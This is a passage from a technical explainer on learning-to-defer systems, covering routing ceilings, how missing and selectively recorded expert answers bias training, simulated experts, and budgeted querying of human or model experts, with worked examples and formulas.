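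The difference is the part of the ceiling that no such router can reach. Chen calculated it from 30 stored responses per question from each of 11 models. It averaged 0.37 percentage points on the school mathematics set GSM8K, 3.54 on MATH-500 and 5.10 on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA. With one stored response per model, the same calculation always gives zero, because a model that was right once appears to be right every time.

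The difference can be much larger. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied 21 models on tests including BigCodeBench, a programming test. The best single model scored 35.8% on BigCodeBench. They estimated that a router with perfect knowledge of each model's reliability on each problem would score 49.1%, and that a perfect judge who saw one answer from every model would score 66.7%. Only the judge's score corresponds to picking the right answer in hindsight, and achieving it requires running all 21 models.

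The wildlife study by Bondi and colleagues gives a ceiling of this kind for people. On stored volunteer labels for camera-trap images, a single human scored 0.961 and the model 0.972, while "perfect" deferral would score 0.994. The extra 2.2 points over the model come from the 22 images in every 1,000 where the model was wrong and the volunteer's stored label was right. To find all of these images, a rule would have to detect when the model was wrong. Because the task had only two answers, animal or no animal, a rule that could do this could also reverse the model's mistakes and score 100% without a volunteer. This makes 0.994 a poor target for a real deferral rule. The best achievable score is between 0.972, which the system gets by never deferring, and 0.994.

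The figure does suggest that the human and the model tended to fail on the same difficult images. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about one image in 1,000, and the ceiling would have been 0.999. Instead, both were wrong on about six in 1,000. The study also lists an accuracy of 1.0 for the volunteers' consensus, but only because the consensus served as the true label.

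### What repeated queries add

Asking an expert about the same case several times lets us estimate how reliable the expert is on it. A single wrong answer is weak evidence of low reliability, since an expert who is right 95% of the time on that case would still be wrong one time in 20. After $n$ wrong answers and no right ones, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the expert's accuracy is $1-0.05^{1/n}$. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) applies this limit to language models that failed a question 16 times out of 16. Their true success rate on that question could still be as high as 17.1%.

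Repeated answers also let researchers put error bars on a replay score that reflect variation in the expert's answers. They can swap in a different one of the expert's answers for each case, recalculate the system's accuracy, and see how much it changes. With only one stored answer per case, they can vary the test cases but not the expert's answers.

Averaging a few runs does not fully correct the bias in a hindsight ceiling, because choosing the model with the best average favours models that happened to do well in those runs. With ten runs per question and model, Fowler and colleagues found a ceiling on BigCodeBench of 53.6% before correction and 49.1% after. Across their 16 benchmarks, the average ceiling fell only from 89.4% to 88.8%. In their simplest analysis, this bias shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes about four times as many. A simple precaution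 is to choose the model on some of the runs and score it on the others.

Finally, repeated answers to the same case show whether a live system should ask the expert again. On a yes-or-no case that an expert gets right 80% of the time, the majority of three independent answers is right 89.6% of the time. If the expert is right 40% of the time, the majority is right less often, at 35.2%. If the expert makes the same mistake every time, asking again changes nothing. An expert may also remember the first answer, so repeats need a gap between them.

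Asking a language model again is easy but can be expensive. Fowler and colleagues estimate that ten attempts from each of the 21 models would raise the perfect judge's score on BigCodeBench from 66.7% to 77.5%, at more than 70 times the cost of the best single model. Software tests can sometimes serve as the judge for code, but for an X-ray, finding a judge who knows the right answer is the original problem.

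### Language models as stored experts

A language model run on a provider's servers usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, so accuracy measured from outputs stored at one temperature may be wrong for another. Fowler and colleagues scored how consistently models succeed or fail on each question at the providers' default settings. The scale runs from 0%, for a model that is right half the time on every question, to 100%, for one that is always right or always wrong on each question. Scores ranged from 76.3% for GLM-4.6 to 90.2% for GPT-5-mini.

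Li and colleagues built their 2026 benchmark from precomputed outputs of 33 models on 21 datasets, so a researcher can test a router by looking up the answers of the models it selects. They generated the outputs at a temperature of 0.2, which keeps randomness low. The part of the benchmark with 20 small models has 11,480 questions and 229,600 outputs, one per model and question. Li and colleagues test each router five times, changing which questions are used for training and testing but reusing the same outputs. The spread of results therefore doesn't include variation in a model's answers to the same question.

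That omission affects one of the benchmark's main findings. On 410 test questions, at most three of the 20 models were right, and two of the leading routers scored 24.6% and 23.2%. Li and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find the rare model that can answer. But some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time, but the model a router chose would be right only 25% of the time. Recording several outputs from each model on the same question would help distinguish ability from luck.

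Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between routers and the ceiling. After correcting for luck, Fowler and colleagues still found that a router that knew the models' reliability perfectly would make 54% fewer errors on average than the best single model. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routing methods and found that they levelled off at similar accuracies, far below the ceiling. It suggests giving routers evidence from the models' first attempts, because the question alone may not show which model will struggle.

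Stored outputs also come from one version of a model. Li and colleagues list some models with a date in the name, such as DeepSeek-v3-0324, and others by product name only, such as Gemini-2.5-pro. Their account of data collection includes no step for rerunning a model after its provider changes it. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends calling a dated snapshot instead of a general name such as "gpt-4o", which a provider can redirect to a newer model without notice.

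A dated snapshot helps only while the provider keeps it running. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) lists three months' notice for one GPT-4.1 snapshot, which shuts down on 14 January 2027. It also records that Google routes requests for gemini-3.7-flash to version 3.8 from 8 October 2026, so anyone who stored answers from 3.7 would get live answers from a different expert under the old name. Providers announce dates for retirements, but they may also change how they serve a model without announcing a date or changing its version. A team that resends an old question and gets a different answer can't tell from that answer alone whether the provider changed something or the model sampled a different response. To tell, the team needs repeated outputs from before and after the suspected change, or a comparison of average accuracy over many questions.

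## Missing expert answers and simulated experts

Organisations rarely have a training table with every expert's answer to every case, because they pay experts to settle difficult cases rather than label easy ones. Researchers either use a model of the expert to fill in the missing answers or simulate the expert entirely.

### Why the files have gaps

At the 5% review rate in the fraud example from Leitão and colleagues, a team of ten analysts would see only the hardest 500 of 10,000 purchases. A complete table would hold 100,000 answers, one from each analyst for each purchase. If one analyst reviews each deferred purchase, the team records only 500 of those answers, or 0.5%. If all ten reviewed each one, the team would review only 50 purchases in the time it now takes to review 500.

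Running the system for longer doesn't fill in the missing expert answers. When fraudsters change their methods and the shop has to retrain, the purchases that the classifier handled itself still have no expert answer. Leitão and colleagues argue this from how fraud teams work and did not test it experimentally.

The usual way to handle missing expert answers is *imputation*, which means fitting a model of the expert to the answered cases and using it to fill in the rest. Mozannar and Sontag suggested this in 2020. Leitão and colleagues object that it fails when the answered cases differ systematically from the unanswered ones, as they do whenever an earlier system selected which cases to send to the expert.

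### Random gaps and chosen gaps

Suppose a shop has 10,000 purchases of three kinds, and its analyst has time to review 500. The shop could pick the 500 at random or send the analyst the purchases on which its classifier is least confident. The classifier is overconfident about gift cards, so under the second policy the analyst receives no gift card purchases.

| Kind of purchase | Number | Classifier right | Analyst right | Answers if picked at random | Answers if picked by low confidence |
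|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,200 | 99% | 97% | 460 | 0 |
| Gift cards | 300 | 80% | 95% | 15 | 0 |
| Unusual | 500 | 60% | 70% | 25 | 500 |

If the 500 purchases are picked at random, the analyst is right on about 478 of them, or 95.6%, which matches the analyst's accuracy on all 10,000. Fifteen answers about gift cards give only a rough estimate, but it is right on average, and imputation can use it.

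When the 500 rows are chosen for low confidence, the analyst is right on 350 of them, or 70%. A model fitted to those answers has data only on unusual purchases, so it will probably fill the other 9,500 rows with answers that are right about 70% of the time. A deferral rule trained on the filled table then leaves gift cards to the classifier, because the classifier is right on 80% of them and the analyst appears to be right on only 70%. The new rule sends the analyst the same 500 unusual purchases as the old one and gains 50 right decisions over the classifier alone. Sending all 300 gift cards and 200 unusual purchases would be the best use of the analyst's time, with a gain of 45 + 20 = 65 right decisions.

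A cleverer imputation model would not help. An analyst who was right on only half of the gift cards would have left exactly the same file, so nothing in it can distinguish the two analysts. (The example assumes that the shop knows every true label, although past decisions can hide those too.)

Selectively missing answers do less harm when the old system sent the expert at least some cases of every kind and chose them using only recorded features. Evaluators can then estimate the analyst's accuracy on each kind separately and apply it to the unreviewed cases of the same kind. This fails if the choice also depended on unrecorded information. For example, if a supervisor listened to customers' calls and passed on only the suspicious cases, the reviewed gift card cases would differ from the rest in a way the features don't show. Statisticians call such answers "missing not at random".

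Common deferral rules produce lopsided samples. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, applied three of them to chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training cases. With about 10% of all cases deferred, the rules deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. In a second test, on tweets, making one class scarcer in the training data raised its share of the deferred cases from about half to about nine-tenths under all three rules. A log of expert answers from any of these systems would over-represent the class that was rarest in the training data.

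### Artificial answers from a few real ones

Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, fill the gaps in three steps.

1. *Embedding*. They train a network on the true labels of all the training images. The network turns each image into a short list of numbers, and images that matter to the task in similar ways get similar lists.
2. *Expertise predictor*. They train a small model on these lists to predict whether the expert will be right or wrong. It also learns from images without expert answers. In one version, a confident prediction for a lightly altered image becomes the training target for a heavily altered copy of the same image.
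3. *Artificial answers*. Where the model predicts that the expert would be right, they fill in the true label. Where it predicts an error, they fill in one of the wrong labels at random, each equally likely.

Any ordinary deferral method can then train on the completed table. Hemmer and colleagues tried three, first with simulated experts on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs that they sorted into 20 classes. With six answers per class, only 120 of the 40,000 training images had an expert answer, so 99.7% of the answers were missing. Mozannar and Sontag's method still reached about 99% of the accuracy it had with a complete table. The second test used a real radiologist's answers about airspace opacity in 2,350 chest X-rays. With 12 of those answers, all three methods reached about 99% of their full-table accuracy, and the systems were more accurate than either the radiologist or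 the classifier alone.

A system that reaches 99% of full accuracy can still lose much of the benefit of deferral if deferral adds only a few points. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the system scored 92% and the classifier alone 88%. Losing 1% of the system's accuracy would remove 0.92 points, almost a quarter of the 4-point benefit.

The radiologist's results also leave some doubt about what the expertise predictor learned. On a scale where 100 is perfect, one version scored 92.29 with eight real answers and 91.96 with 500. The score didn't improve with about sixty times as many answers, which is consistent with the predictor having learned little except that this radiologist is usually right.

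The third step also rounds the expert's reliability up or down. Suppose the radiologist is right on 70% of a certain type of X-ray, and the predictor estimates this correctly. Since "right" is the more likely outcome, every artificial answer for that type will be right. The deferral rule then treats the radiologist as nearly perfect and may defer these X-rays even if the classifier is right on 85% of them. Making each artificial answer right with probability 0.7 would avoid this.

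Hemmer and colleagues chose the answered images at random, with equal numbers from each class. This matches a hospital asking a new radiologist to read a dozen selected scans, but it doesn't test the use of answers recorded by an earlier deferral system. An organisation can also pay experts for the most useful missing answers instead of imputing them, a problem that *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) studies.

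### Missing answers as hidden variables

If each missing expert answer is filled in with one definite answer, early mistakes affect everything trained afterwards. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) keeps the uncertainty by giving each possible answer a probability. Its system has a model of each expert, a classifier, and a *gate* that chooses the classifier or one of the experts to answer each case. Training uses expectation-maximisation, a standard method for data with unobserved values, and repeats three steps.

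1. Use the current models to estimate the probability of each possible missing answer, and the probability that each team member is the right choice for the case.
2. Adjust the second set of probabilities so that everyone's workload falls within set limits.
3. Retrain the gate, the classifier and the expert models, weighting each possibility by its probability.

If $q_i(m)$ is the probability that case $i$ goes to team member $m$, the workload limits over $N$ training cases are

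$$\varepsilon_m^{\text{low}}\;\leq\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i(m)\;\leq\;\varepsilon_m^{\text{high}}.$$

The second step changes the original probabilities as little as possible to meet these limits. With three experts and a classifier, setting both limits near 25% gives each of the four about a quarter of the cases.

Nguyen and colleagues took complete tables and removed between 20% and 70% of each expert's answers at random. They scored each method by the area under its accuracy-coverage curve. One rival left the gaps empty and let the gate choose only among experts who had answered. Another filled the gaps with a separate model of each expert, in the manner of Hemmer and colleagues. The scores with 70% of answers missing were:

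| Dataset | Experts | Complete table | Gaps left empty | Gaps filled first | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2 simulated | 75.38 | 67.68 | 66.52 | 71.19 |
| Chaoyang (tissue images) | 2 human | 89.49 | 87.09 | 86.92 | 88.41 |
| MiceBone (microscope images) | 8 human | 79.58 | 81.31 | 82.55 | 83.10 |

Their method also led on chest X-rays with 20% of the answers missing, scoring 93.40 against 92.26 for the best rival.

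On MiceBone, every method did better with most answers missing than with the complete table. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to experts whose accuracy differed between the training and test images. With complete data, the basic method favoured the expert with the best training record, who did less well on the test images. The result shows how easily a system can rely too heavily on one expert's past record, but it is not evidence that missing answers help.

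Limiting the workload reduced accuracy only slightly on Chaoyang. With three experts, half the answers missing and a target coverage of 25%, the unrestricted system was 97.42% accurate, and sharing the work about equally gave 96.35%. The unrestricted system sent 46% of all images to the best expert, who was right 99% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this expert might be less accurate under the heavier load, which a replay of stored answers could not show. On MiceBone, equal sharing improved accuracy, probably because it stopped the system from depending on one misleading record. The method needs a separate model for every expert, so training takes a lot of computation for large teams.

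### One answer per case and a fixed capacity

DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework) is closer to how a fraud team works. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, designed it for datasets in which only one analyst has answered each case. An *alert model* first flags suspicious applications, and DeCCaF then assigns each alert to a decision-maker.

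1. Train a classifier to estimate the chance that an application is fraudulent.
2. Train a single model of the whole team. It takes the features of a case and the identity of an analyst, and returns the chance that this analyst would be right. Analysts with few answers benefit from patterns the team shares.
3. For each batch of alerts, such as a day's work, find the assignment with the highest total chance of right decisions that respects everyone's capacity.

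For each case $i$ and option $a$ (an analyst or one of the classifier's two possible answers), let $A_{i,a}$ be 1 if the system takes that option and 0 otherwise. The third step solves

$$\max_A\;\sum_i\sum_a \hat P(\text{right}\mid x_i,a)\,A_{i,a},$$

subject to one option per case and a set number of cases, $H_a$, for each analyst. Treating the batch as a whole matters when one analyst is better than everyone else at everything. A rule that looked at each case alone would send that analyst all of them, while this one saves the analyst for the cases where colleagues are most likely to fail. Capacity enters only at this last step, so a manager can change it when someone is ill without retraining the models.

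Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public set of one million synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% are fraudulent. They simulated nine analysts and gave each alert in the training period to one of them at random, so eight of every nine possible answers were missing and each analyst had answered about 2,900 alerts. They built six scenarios from two alert rates and three ratios between the cost of rejecting an honest applicant and the cost of accepting a fraudster.

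In the scenario with the lower alert rate and the middle cost ratio, the classifier alone cost 4.58 per 100 alerts, on a scale where accepting one fraudster costs 1. Random assignment cost 4.0, a method with a separate model for each analyst cost 3.63, and DeCCaF cost 3.4. Across the scenarios, Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%. DeCCaF was significantly better than the separate-model method in five scenarios. In the sixth, it beat random assignment in only 56% of the tests, too few to rule out chance.

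DeCCaF avoids part of the selection problem because it assigns only alerts, and the analysts in the file also saw only alerts. It never has to predict how an analyst would treat an application that wasn't flagged. The test still assumes that alerts were assigned to analysts at random. Once DeCCaF is running, it decides which analyst sees each alert, so the answers missing from the next file won't be missing at random. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving each analyst some randomly selected cases, which would provide unbiased data for retraining and for evaluating the analysts.

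None of the three methods has been tested in the way that Leitão and colleagues' criticism calls for, because all three experiments used some form of random selection. Researchers could run that test with existing data by taking a complete table, hiding every answer that a low-confidence rule would not have requested, training on the rest, and scoring the result against the hidden answers.

### How researchers simulate an expert

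Alves and colleagues simulated the analysts in DeCCaF because they found no large public dataset with answers from several experts. Most simulated experts take the true label and change it with some probability. They differ mainly in what that probability depends on.

Under *uniform noise*, the expert is right with the same probability $a$ on every case. The best rule then defers whenever the classifier's confidence is at or below $a$, which is Chow's reject option with a penalty of $1-a$. An experiment with such an expert therefore cannot show whether a system has learned which cases the expert is better at.

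Uniform noise also makes the expert too accurate on hard cases. Mozannar and Sontag drew their expert's answers from real CIFAR-10H answers, and this expert was about two percentage points less accurate on the deferred images than overall. An expert with uniform noise would be as accurate on the deferred images as overall. Since the system deferred 48% of the images, using such an expert would raise the system's accuracy by about one point, roughly doubling its lead over the expert alone.

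When simulated experts have *class-specific skill*, the deferral rule can learn which classes each expert handles well. In Nguyen and colleagues' photograph experiment, each expert was right on ten classes and wrong half the time on the other ten. Hemmer and colleagues varied skill more finely, across the 100 subclasses in CIFAR-100. Their stronger simulated expert was always right on 90 subclasses and tended to confuse similar subclasses on the other ten. Within a subclass, however, its accuracy did not depend on whether the photograph was blurred or sharp.

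*Feature-dependent errors* vary from case to case. Alves and colleagues gave each analyst a score $s(x)$, a weighted sum of the application's features and the alert model's output, and set

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{honest},x)=\sigma(\beta_0-\alpha s(x)),\qquad P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{fraud},x)=\sigma(\beta_1+\alpha s(x)).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ set the basic error rates, and $\alpha$ controls how much the case affects them. With $\beta_0=-1$ and $\alpha=4$, an analyst wrongly rejects 12% of honest applicants at a score of 0.25, 27% at 0 and 50% at −0.25. Each analyst has different weights, so they find different applications difficult. All give some weight to the alert model and become stricter when its predicted risk is high.

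### What simulation allows and what it leaves out

A simulated expert can answer every case at no cost, so researchers can build a complete table of answers, hide any part of it and measure the effect exactly. They also know the expert's true reliability on each case, which real data cannot establish, and can change one property while holding the others constant. Alves and colleagues varied the costs and found that the cost ratio affected which method gave better-calibrated estimates of analyst accuracy.

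Simulated experts meet the assumptions of a fixed expert by design, unless researchers add an effect such as fatigue. They also usually lack the outside information that real experts draw on. In Alves and colleagues' simulation, for a given true label, an analyst's chance of error depends only on features and a score that the system can also use. A real analyst might phone the customer and become much more reliable on that case because of information that isn't in the features.

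The designers also decide how good the simulated experts are. Alves and colleagues drew each analyst's average cost from a range centred on the classifier's own cost, and capped it at 70% of the cost of rejecting every alert. They reasoned that deferring to much weaker analysts would bring no benefit. As a result, random assignment had a lower cost than the classifier alone in all six scenarios, even though it doesn't learn which analyst to ask. The gap between DeCCaF and the classifier therefore partly reflects how good Alves and colleagues made the analysts, while comparing DeCCaF with random assignment is informative about the method.

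### Circular tests

A test becomes circular when researchers build the simulated expert from the same assumption as the method. For example, a method might estimate the expert's accuracy for each category of photograph, where half the photographs show cats, half show dogs, and the classifier is right on 75% of each. If the simulated expert is right on 90% of cats and 50% of dogs, the method learns to defer on cats, and the system scores 82.5%. But a real expert might be right on 90% of sharp photographs and 50% of blurred ones, whatever the animal. If half of each category is blurred, the method estimates 70% for both categories, never defers, and the system scores 75%. The 82.5% is correct for the simulated expert, but it depends on the assumption that the expert's accuracy varies by category, which doesn't hold for the real expert.

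Hemmer and colleagues' photograph experiment has some of this circularity. They chose most of the simulated expert's strong subclasses for their similarity to one another, as measured by the image network EfficientNet-B1. Their method then used an embedding from the same type of network to look for the expert's strengths. The expert was also always right on its strong subclasses, so rounding its reliability up introduced no error there. They acknowledge that they built in the link between features and skill. The radiologist test is better evidence for their method because nobody built in that link.

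DeCCaF's experiment is circular in a looser sense, because its team model uses the same features that generate the analysts' errors. Even so, at the lowest cost ratio, the model ranked the analysts' chances of being right worse than random guessing would. Any gain there probably came from choosing which alerts to leave to the classifier.

A mismatch between expert and method can also make a method look worse than it is. Nguyen and colleagues' simulated experts made errors at random within their weak classes, so two nearly identical photographs could get different answers. Methods that first fill in the missing answers assume that similar images get similar answers, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute these methods' poor scores on CIFAR-100 to this mismatch. On that dataset, filling the gaps did worse than leaving them empty at all three rates of missing answers. On MiceBone, which has eight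 human experts, one of the two filling methods did better than leaving the gaps empty at every rate. Other differences between the datasets may have contributed, but a researcher who tested only with the simulated experts would have discarded a method that helped with the human ones.

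## Choosing which expert answers to buy during training

An organisation that can still reach its experts while training a deferral system can buy some of the missing answers instead of imputing them all. A complete table of answers is usually too expensive, as it was for the ten fraud analysts, so the organisation has to choose which answers to buy.

The task resembles *active learning*, in which a program chooses the examples that people label. In ordinary active learning, the buyer pays for the true label. Here the training data already contain the label, perhaps from a laboratory test, and the unknown is how each expert would answer. Knowing that an X-ray shows pneumonia doesn't reveal whether a particular radiologist would spot it. With several experts, the buyer also has to choose whom to ask. (Learning during operation is harder, because the system then usually sees only the result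 of the decision it took.)

Buying fewer expert answers saves the most when the labels come from a source other than experts. If each label is a consensus of three radiologists, the organisation has already paid for three expert answers per case, so avoiding a fourth saves comparatively little.

### Setting the chance of a query

In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues first train a classifier, freeze it, and treat it as one more expert. They then look for a deferral rule that picks one expert for each case. They start with a fixed set of candidate rules (2,048 or 4,096 in their experiments) and use the bought answers to eliminate the poor ones.

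For each case $x$, a candidate rule $r$ assigns each expert a share of the total confidence. Every expert $k$ who is right adds a penalty $\ell(r,x,k)$, which is larger when that expert's share is smaller. Experts who are wrong add no penalty. The algorithm goes through the training cases one at a time.

1. Pick one expert $k$ at random. The chance of picking each expert is $q$, and the guarantees are strongest when all experts have the same chance.
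2. Find the largest difference between the penalties that any two surviving rules would incur if this expert were right. With penalties scaled to lie between 0 and 1, that difference is the probability of asking:
$$p=\max_{r,r'}\big[\ell(r,x,k)-\ell(r',x,k)\big].$$
3. Ask the expert with probability $p$. If the expert answers, store the answer with a weight of $1/(qp)$.
4. Recalculate every rule's weighted average loss, and discard the rules that are worse than the best one by more than a margin. The margin shrinks as cases accumulate.

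If all the surviving rules would incur the same penalty, $p$ is zero and the algorithm doesn't buy an answer, because the answer couldn't change their ranking. The algorithm never asks more than one expert about a case.

### A worked example of reweighting

The algorithm asks more often about disputed cases, so the answers it buys are not a fair sample. The weights correct for this. Suppose there are two experts, A and B, and 200 scans, half of them clear and half faint. Expert A is right on 90 clear scans and 50 faint ones, or 70% overall. On the clear scans, the surviving rules' penalties for A range from 0.1 to 0.3, so $p$ is 0.2. On the faint scans they range from 0.1 to 0.9, so $p$ is 0.8. The algorithm picks A half the time, which gives these results on average:

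| Scans | Chance of asking A | Answers bought | Right answers | Weight | Weighted right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clear | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| 100 faint | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 40 | 20 | 2.5 | 50 |

Without weights, A appears to be right on 29 of 50 scans, or 58%. With weights, the total is 140 out of 200, which is the correct 70%. The algorithm applies the same weights to the penalties, so its estimate of each rule's loss is also right on average.

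A typical run would still miss the 70% by about 15 percentage points, and one extra right answer on a clear scan moves the estimate by five. The choice of $p$ limits this noise when the algorithm compares rules. On the clear scans, where the weights are large, any two rules differ by at most 0.2, and dividing by $p$ gives at most 1. The faint scans have the same limit, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is also 1. No single answer can therefore dominate the comparison, however unlikely the algorithm was to ask for it.

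### The guarantees and the measured savings

The first guarantee concerns the quality of the final rule. With $n$ experts, $|R|$ candidate rules and $T$ training cases, the chosen rule's expected loss exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

$$2(n+1)\sqrt{\frac{8}{T-1}\log\frac{2T(T-1)|R|^2}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For two experts, 4,096 rules and 95% confidence, the limit after 10,000 cases is 1.06. The loss itself only runs from 0 to 1, so at that point the guarantee is empty. After a million cases the limit is 0.12. The formula shows that the method eventually works, but it is of little help in planning a budget.

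The second guarantee limits the expected number of queries. If the best candidate has zero loss, this limit grows roughly with the square root of $T$, or with the logarithm of $T$ under a more refined analysis. Otherwise it includes a term proportional to $T$, so the algorithm may go on buying answers at a steady rate. Zero loss is hard to achieve with the logistic penalty used in the experiments. When two experts are both right, a rule can't give both its full confidence, so it always incurs some penalty. Zero loss therefore requires that only one expert be right on each case, which would be unusual in a team of competent radiologists.

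DeSalvo and colleagues tested the method on ten public datasets. They simulated one expert for each class, who was always right on that class and guessed on the others. Accuracy was about the same as when the system asked every expert about every case. On the datasets with two classes, the method made about 35–40% as many queries. (They also write that queries fell by 35–40%, but that would leave at least 60%, and asking only one of the two experts about a case uses no more than 50%.) On the datasets with more classes, and so more experts, it made less than 30% as many.

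Most of this reduction in queries comes from the cap of one query per case. With two experts, simply asking one at random about every case would take 50% of the queries needed to ask both. Choosing cases by disagreement lowers this by only another 10 to 15 percentage points. In one dataset with 26 experts, the cap alone reduces the queries to less than 4%. DeSalvo and colleagues compared their method only with asking every expert, so they didn't show whether it is more accurate than random selection with the same number of answers.

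### Searching for one expert's errors

*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm, Disagreement on Disagreements, for learning where a single expert goes wrong. The algorithm starts with a set of possible error maps, each marking every case as one the expert gets right or wrong. It asks the expert about cases where the maps differ and discards every map that an answer contradicts. It then uses one of the remaining maps to fill in whether the expert is right on other labelled cases, and trains the classifier and deferral rule on those cases.

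The search can require very few expert answers. Suppose an expert is wrong on every case where a single feature exceeds some unknown threshold between 0 and 1. An answer about a case at 0.5 shows which half contains the threshold, and each further answer halves the range again, so seven answers narrow it to less than 0.01. In general, the number of answers grows with the logarithm of one over the permitted error, so cutting the system's permitted error from 10% to 1% roughly doubles it. Charusaie and colleagues' corresponding limit for randomly chosen answers grows about 200-fold. Part of this difference arises because the logarithmic result assumes that some available classifier and deferral rule together make no errors, which the limit for random answers doesn't require.

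The algorithm also assumes that the features determine exactly which cases the expert gets wrong. This is a much stronger assumption than a fixed distribution of answers. If a radiologist is right on 80% of a certain type of scan, a single mistake can permanently eliminate the best map. DeSalvo and colleagues' method tolerates such mistakes better because it discards a rule only when its average loss is clearly higher than that of the best rule.

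Charusaie and colleagues tested their algorithm with a formula in place of a person. Each case had one feature between 0 and 1, and the formula's answer was always right below 0.3 and always wrong above it. The algorithm needed fewer answers to reach a similar error than training on randomly chosen ones did. This confirms that the search works when its assumptions hold, but the test does not show how well the search would work with a person, whose answers are inconsistent.

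Separate training may work better than joint training when the budget covers only a small number of expert answers. Mozannar and Sontag found joint training better on CIFAR-10 when their simulated expert had answered every training image. With the same kind of expert, Charusaie and colleagues found separate training better when the expert had answered only a small share of the images. This is probably because separate training can fit the classifier to all the labelled images, while ordinary joint training uses only those with an expert answer.

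### Adapting to an expert who was not in the training data

Even a well-chosen set of bought answers describes only the experts who gave them. When a new radiologist joins a hospital, an ordinary system must be retrained on answers from her before it can determine when to defer to her. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, instead train a deferral rule that takes as input the case and a small set of answers from whoever is on duty. They suggest that a radiologist could supply these answers by diagnosing a few old cases as a warm-up before a shift.

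In the main version, a neural network turns each warm-up case, with its label and the newcomer's answer, into a list of numbers. The system averages these lists into a description of the newcomer. A refined version gives more weight to warm-up cases that resemble the current one, so for a photograph of a car it relies mostly on how the newcomer did with cars. The network learns which descriptions go with which strengths from a group of training experts. The system doesn't need retraining for a newcomer who is broadly similar to that group.

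Tailor and colleagues used a small simulation to show why the description of the expert matters. They created three experts who were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, and a cluster of cases on which the classifier could only guess between two answers. The experts' average accuracy is about 59%, which is better than guessing, so a system that knows only the average would do best to defer the whole cluster. When the 1% expert is on duty, almost all of those deferred cases would be answered wrongly. Given 60 answers from the expert on duty, the adaptive system deferred nothing to the weakest expert and the whole cluster to the strongest.

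The larger tests used 50 answers from each expert for CIFAR-10 and for traffic signs, and 140 for skin lesions. Tailor and colleagues trained on ten simulated experts, then replaced five of them with new ones for testing. Each expert was perfect on one or more classes and less reliable on the rest. The adaptive system was more accurate than one that modelled the average expert, but its lead shrank as the experts became more alike. Without any answers from a new expert, the classifier handled nearly 99% of the cases itself, which is cautious but loses most of the benefit of having an expert.

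### Skill estimates by class

Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, replace the learned description with a simple count. If the newcomer has answered $n_k$ cases of class $k$ and got $t_k$ of them right, the estimated accuracy on that class is

$$\mu_k=\frac{1+t_k}{2+n_k}.$$

This estimate is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion. Four right answers out of five give an estimate of 71%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Forty out of 50 give 79%, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. The deferral rule can therefore distinguish an expert who is probably good from one with a long record of being good.

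The rule takes six numbers as input for each case. Two are the classifier's confidence in its own answer and in the expert's best class. The other four are the expert's estimated accuracy on each of those two classes and the uncertainty of each estimate. Because the inputs don't include the names of the classes, the rule can apply what it learned from an expert on one disease to an expert on another, even if nobody in the training group specialised in the second.

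The estimate of a newcomer's skill can also include their own opinion of it. At the recommended setting, a fully confident claim carries the same weight as eight answers. If a radiologist claims to be 90% accurate on a class and then gets five out of ten right, the estimate is 66%, compared with 50% without the claim. More answers gradually reduce the effect of an exaggerated claim.

Strong and colleagues also calculate how many answers are enough to identify the expert's best class. With ten classes and 95% confidence, 19 answers per class suffice if the expert is 80 percentage points more accurate on the best class than on any other. If the lead is 20 points, the number rises to 300 per class. Fewer may be enough in practice, and confusing two classes on which the expert is almost equally good does little harm. The calculation still shows why a system can easily learn about specialists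 with one perfect class. The average CIFAR-10H annotator, who was right on 91% of cats, would get five out of five right 62% of the time, so five answers per class would often show no weakness.

The method outperformed earlier methods by up to a relative 28% on four sets of medical images when the new experts' skills differed from those in training. The experts were probably simulated, since Sun and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this study, later claimed to have run the first test on medical images with human answers.

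### Adding an expert without retraining

*No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a system that defers without training a deferral rule. It uses *conformal prediction*, a method that turns a classifier's scores into a set of plausible labels. The user chooses how often the set should contain the true label, such as 99% of the time, and the method uses about 1,000 labelled images to find the score cut-off that achieves this. The classifier answers if the set contains one label, but if it contains several, the system defers to the expert with the best record of telling those labels apart.

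Suppose the set for a blurred photograph is "cat or dog". Expert A is right on 90% of all photographs, but on past photographs of cats and dogs where A answered "cat" or "dog", A was right only 30 times out of 40. Expert B is right on only 80% of all photographs, but was right on 38 out of 40 cats and dogs, so the system sends the photograph to B. Adding an expert requires only a table of that person's past answers, and removing one means deleting the table.

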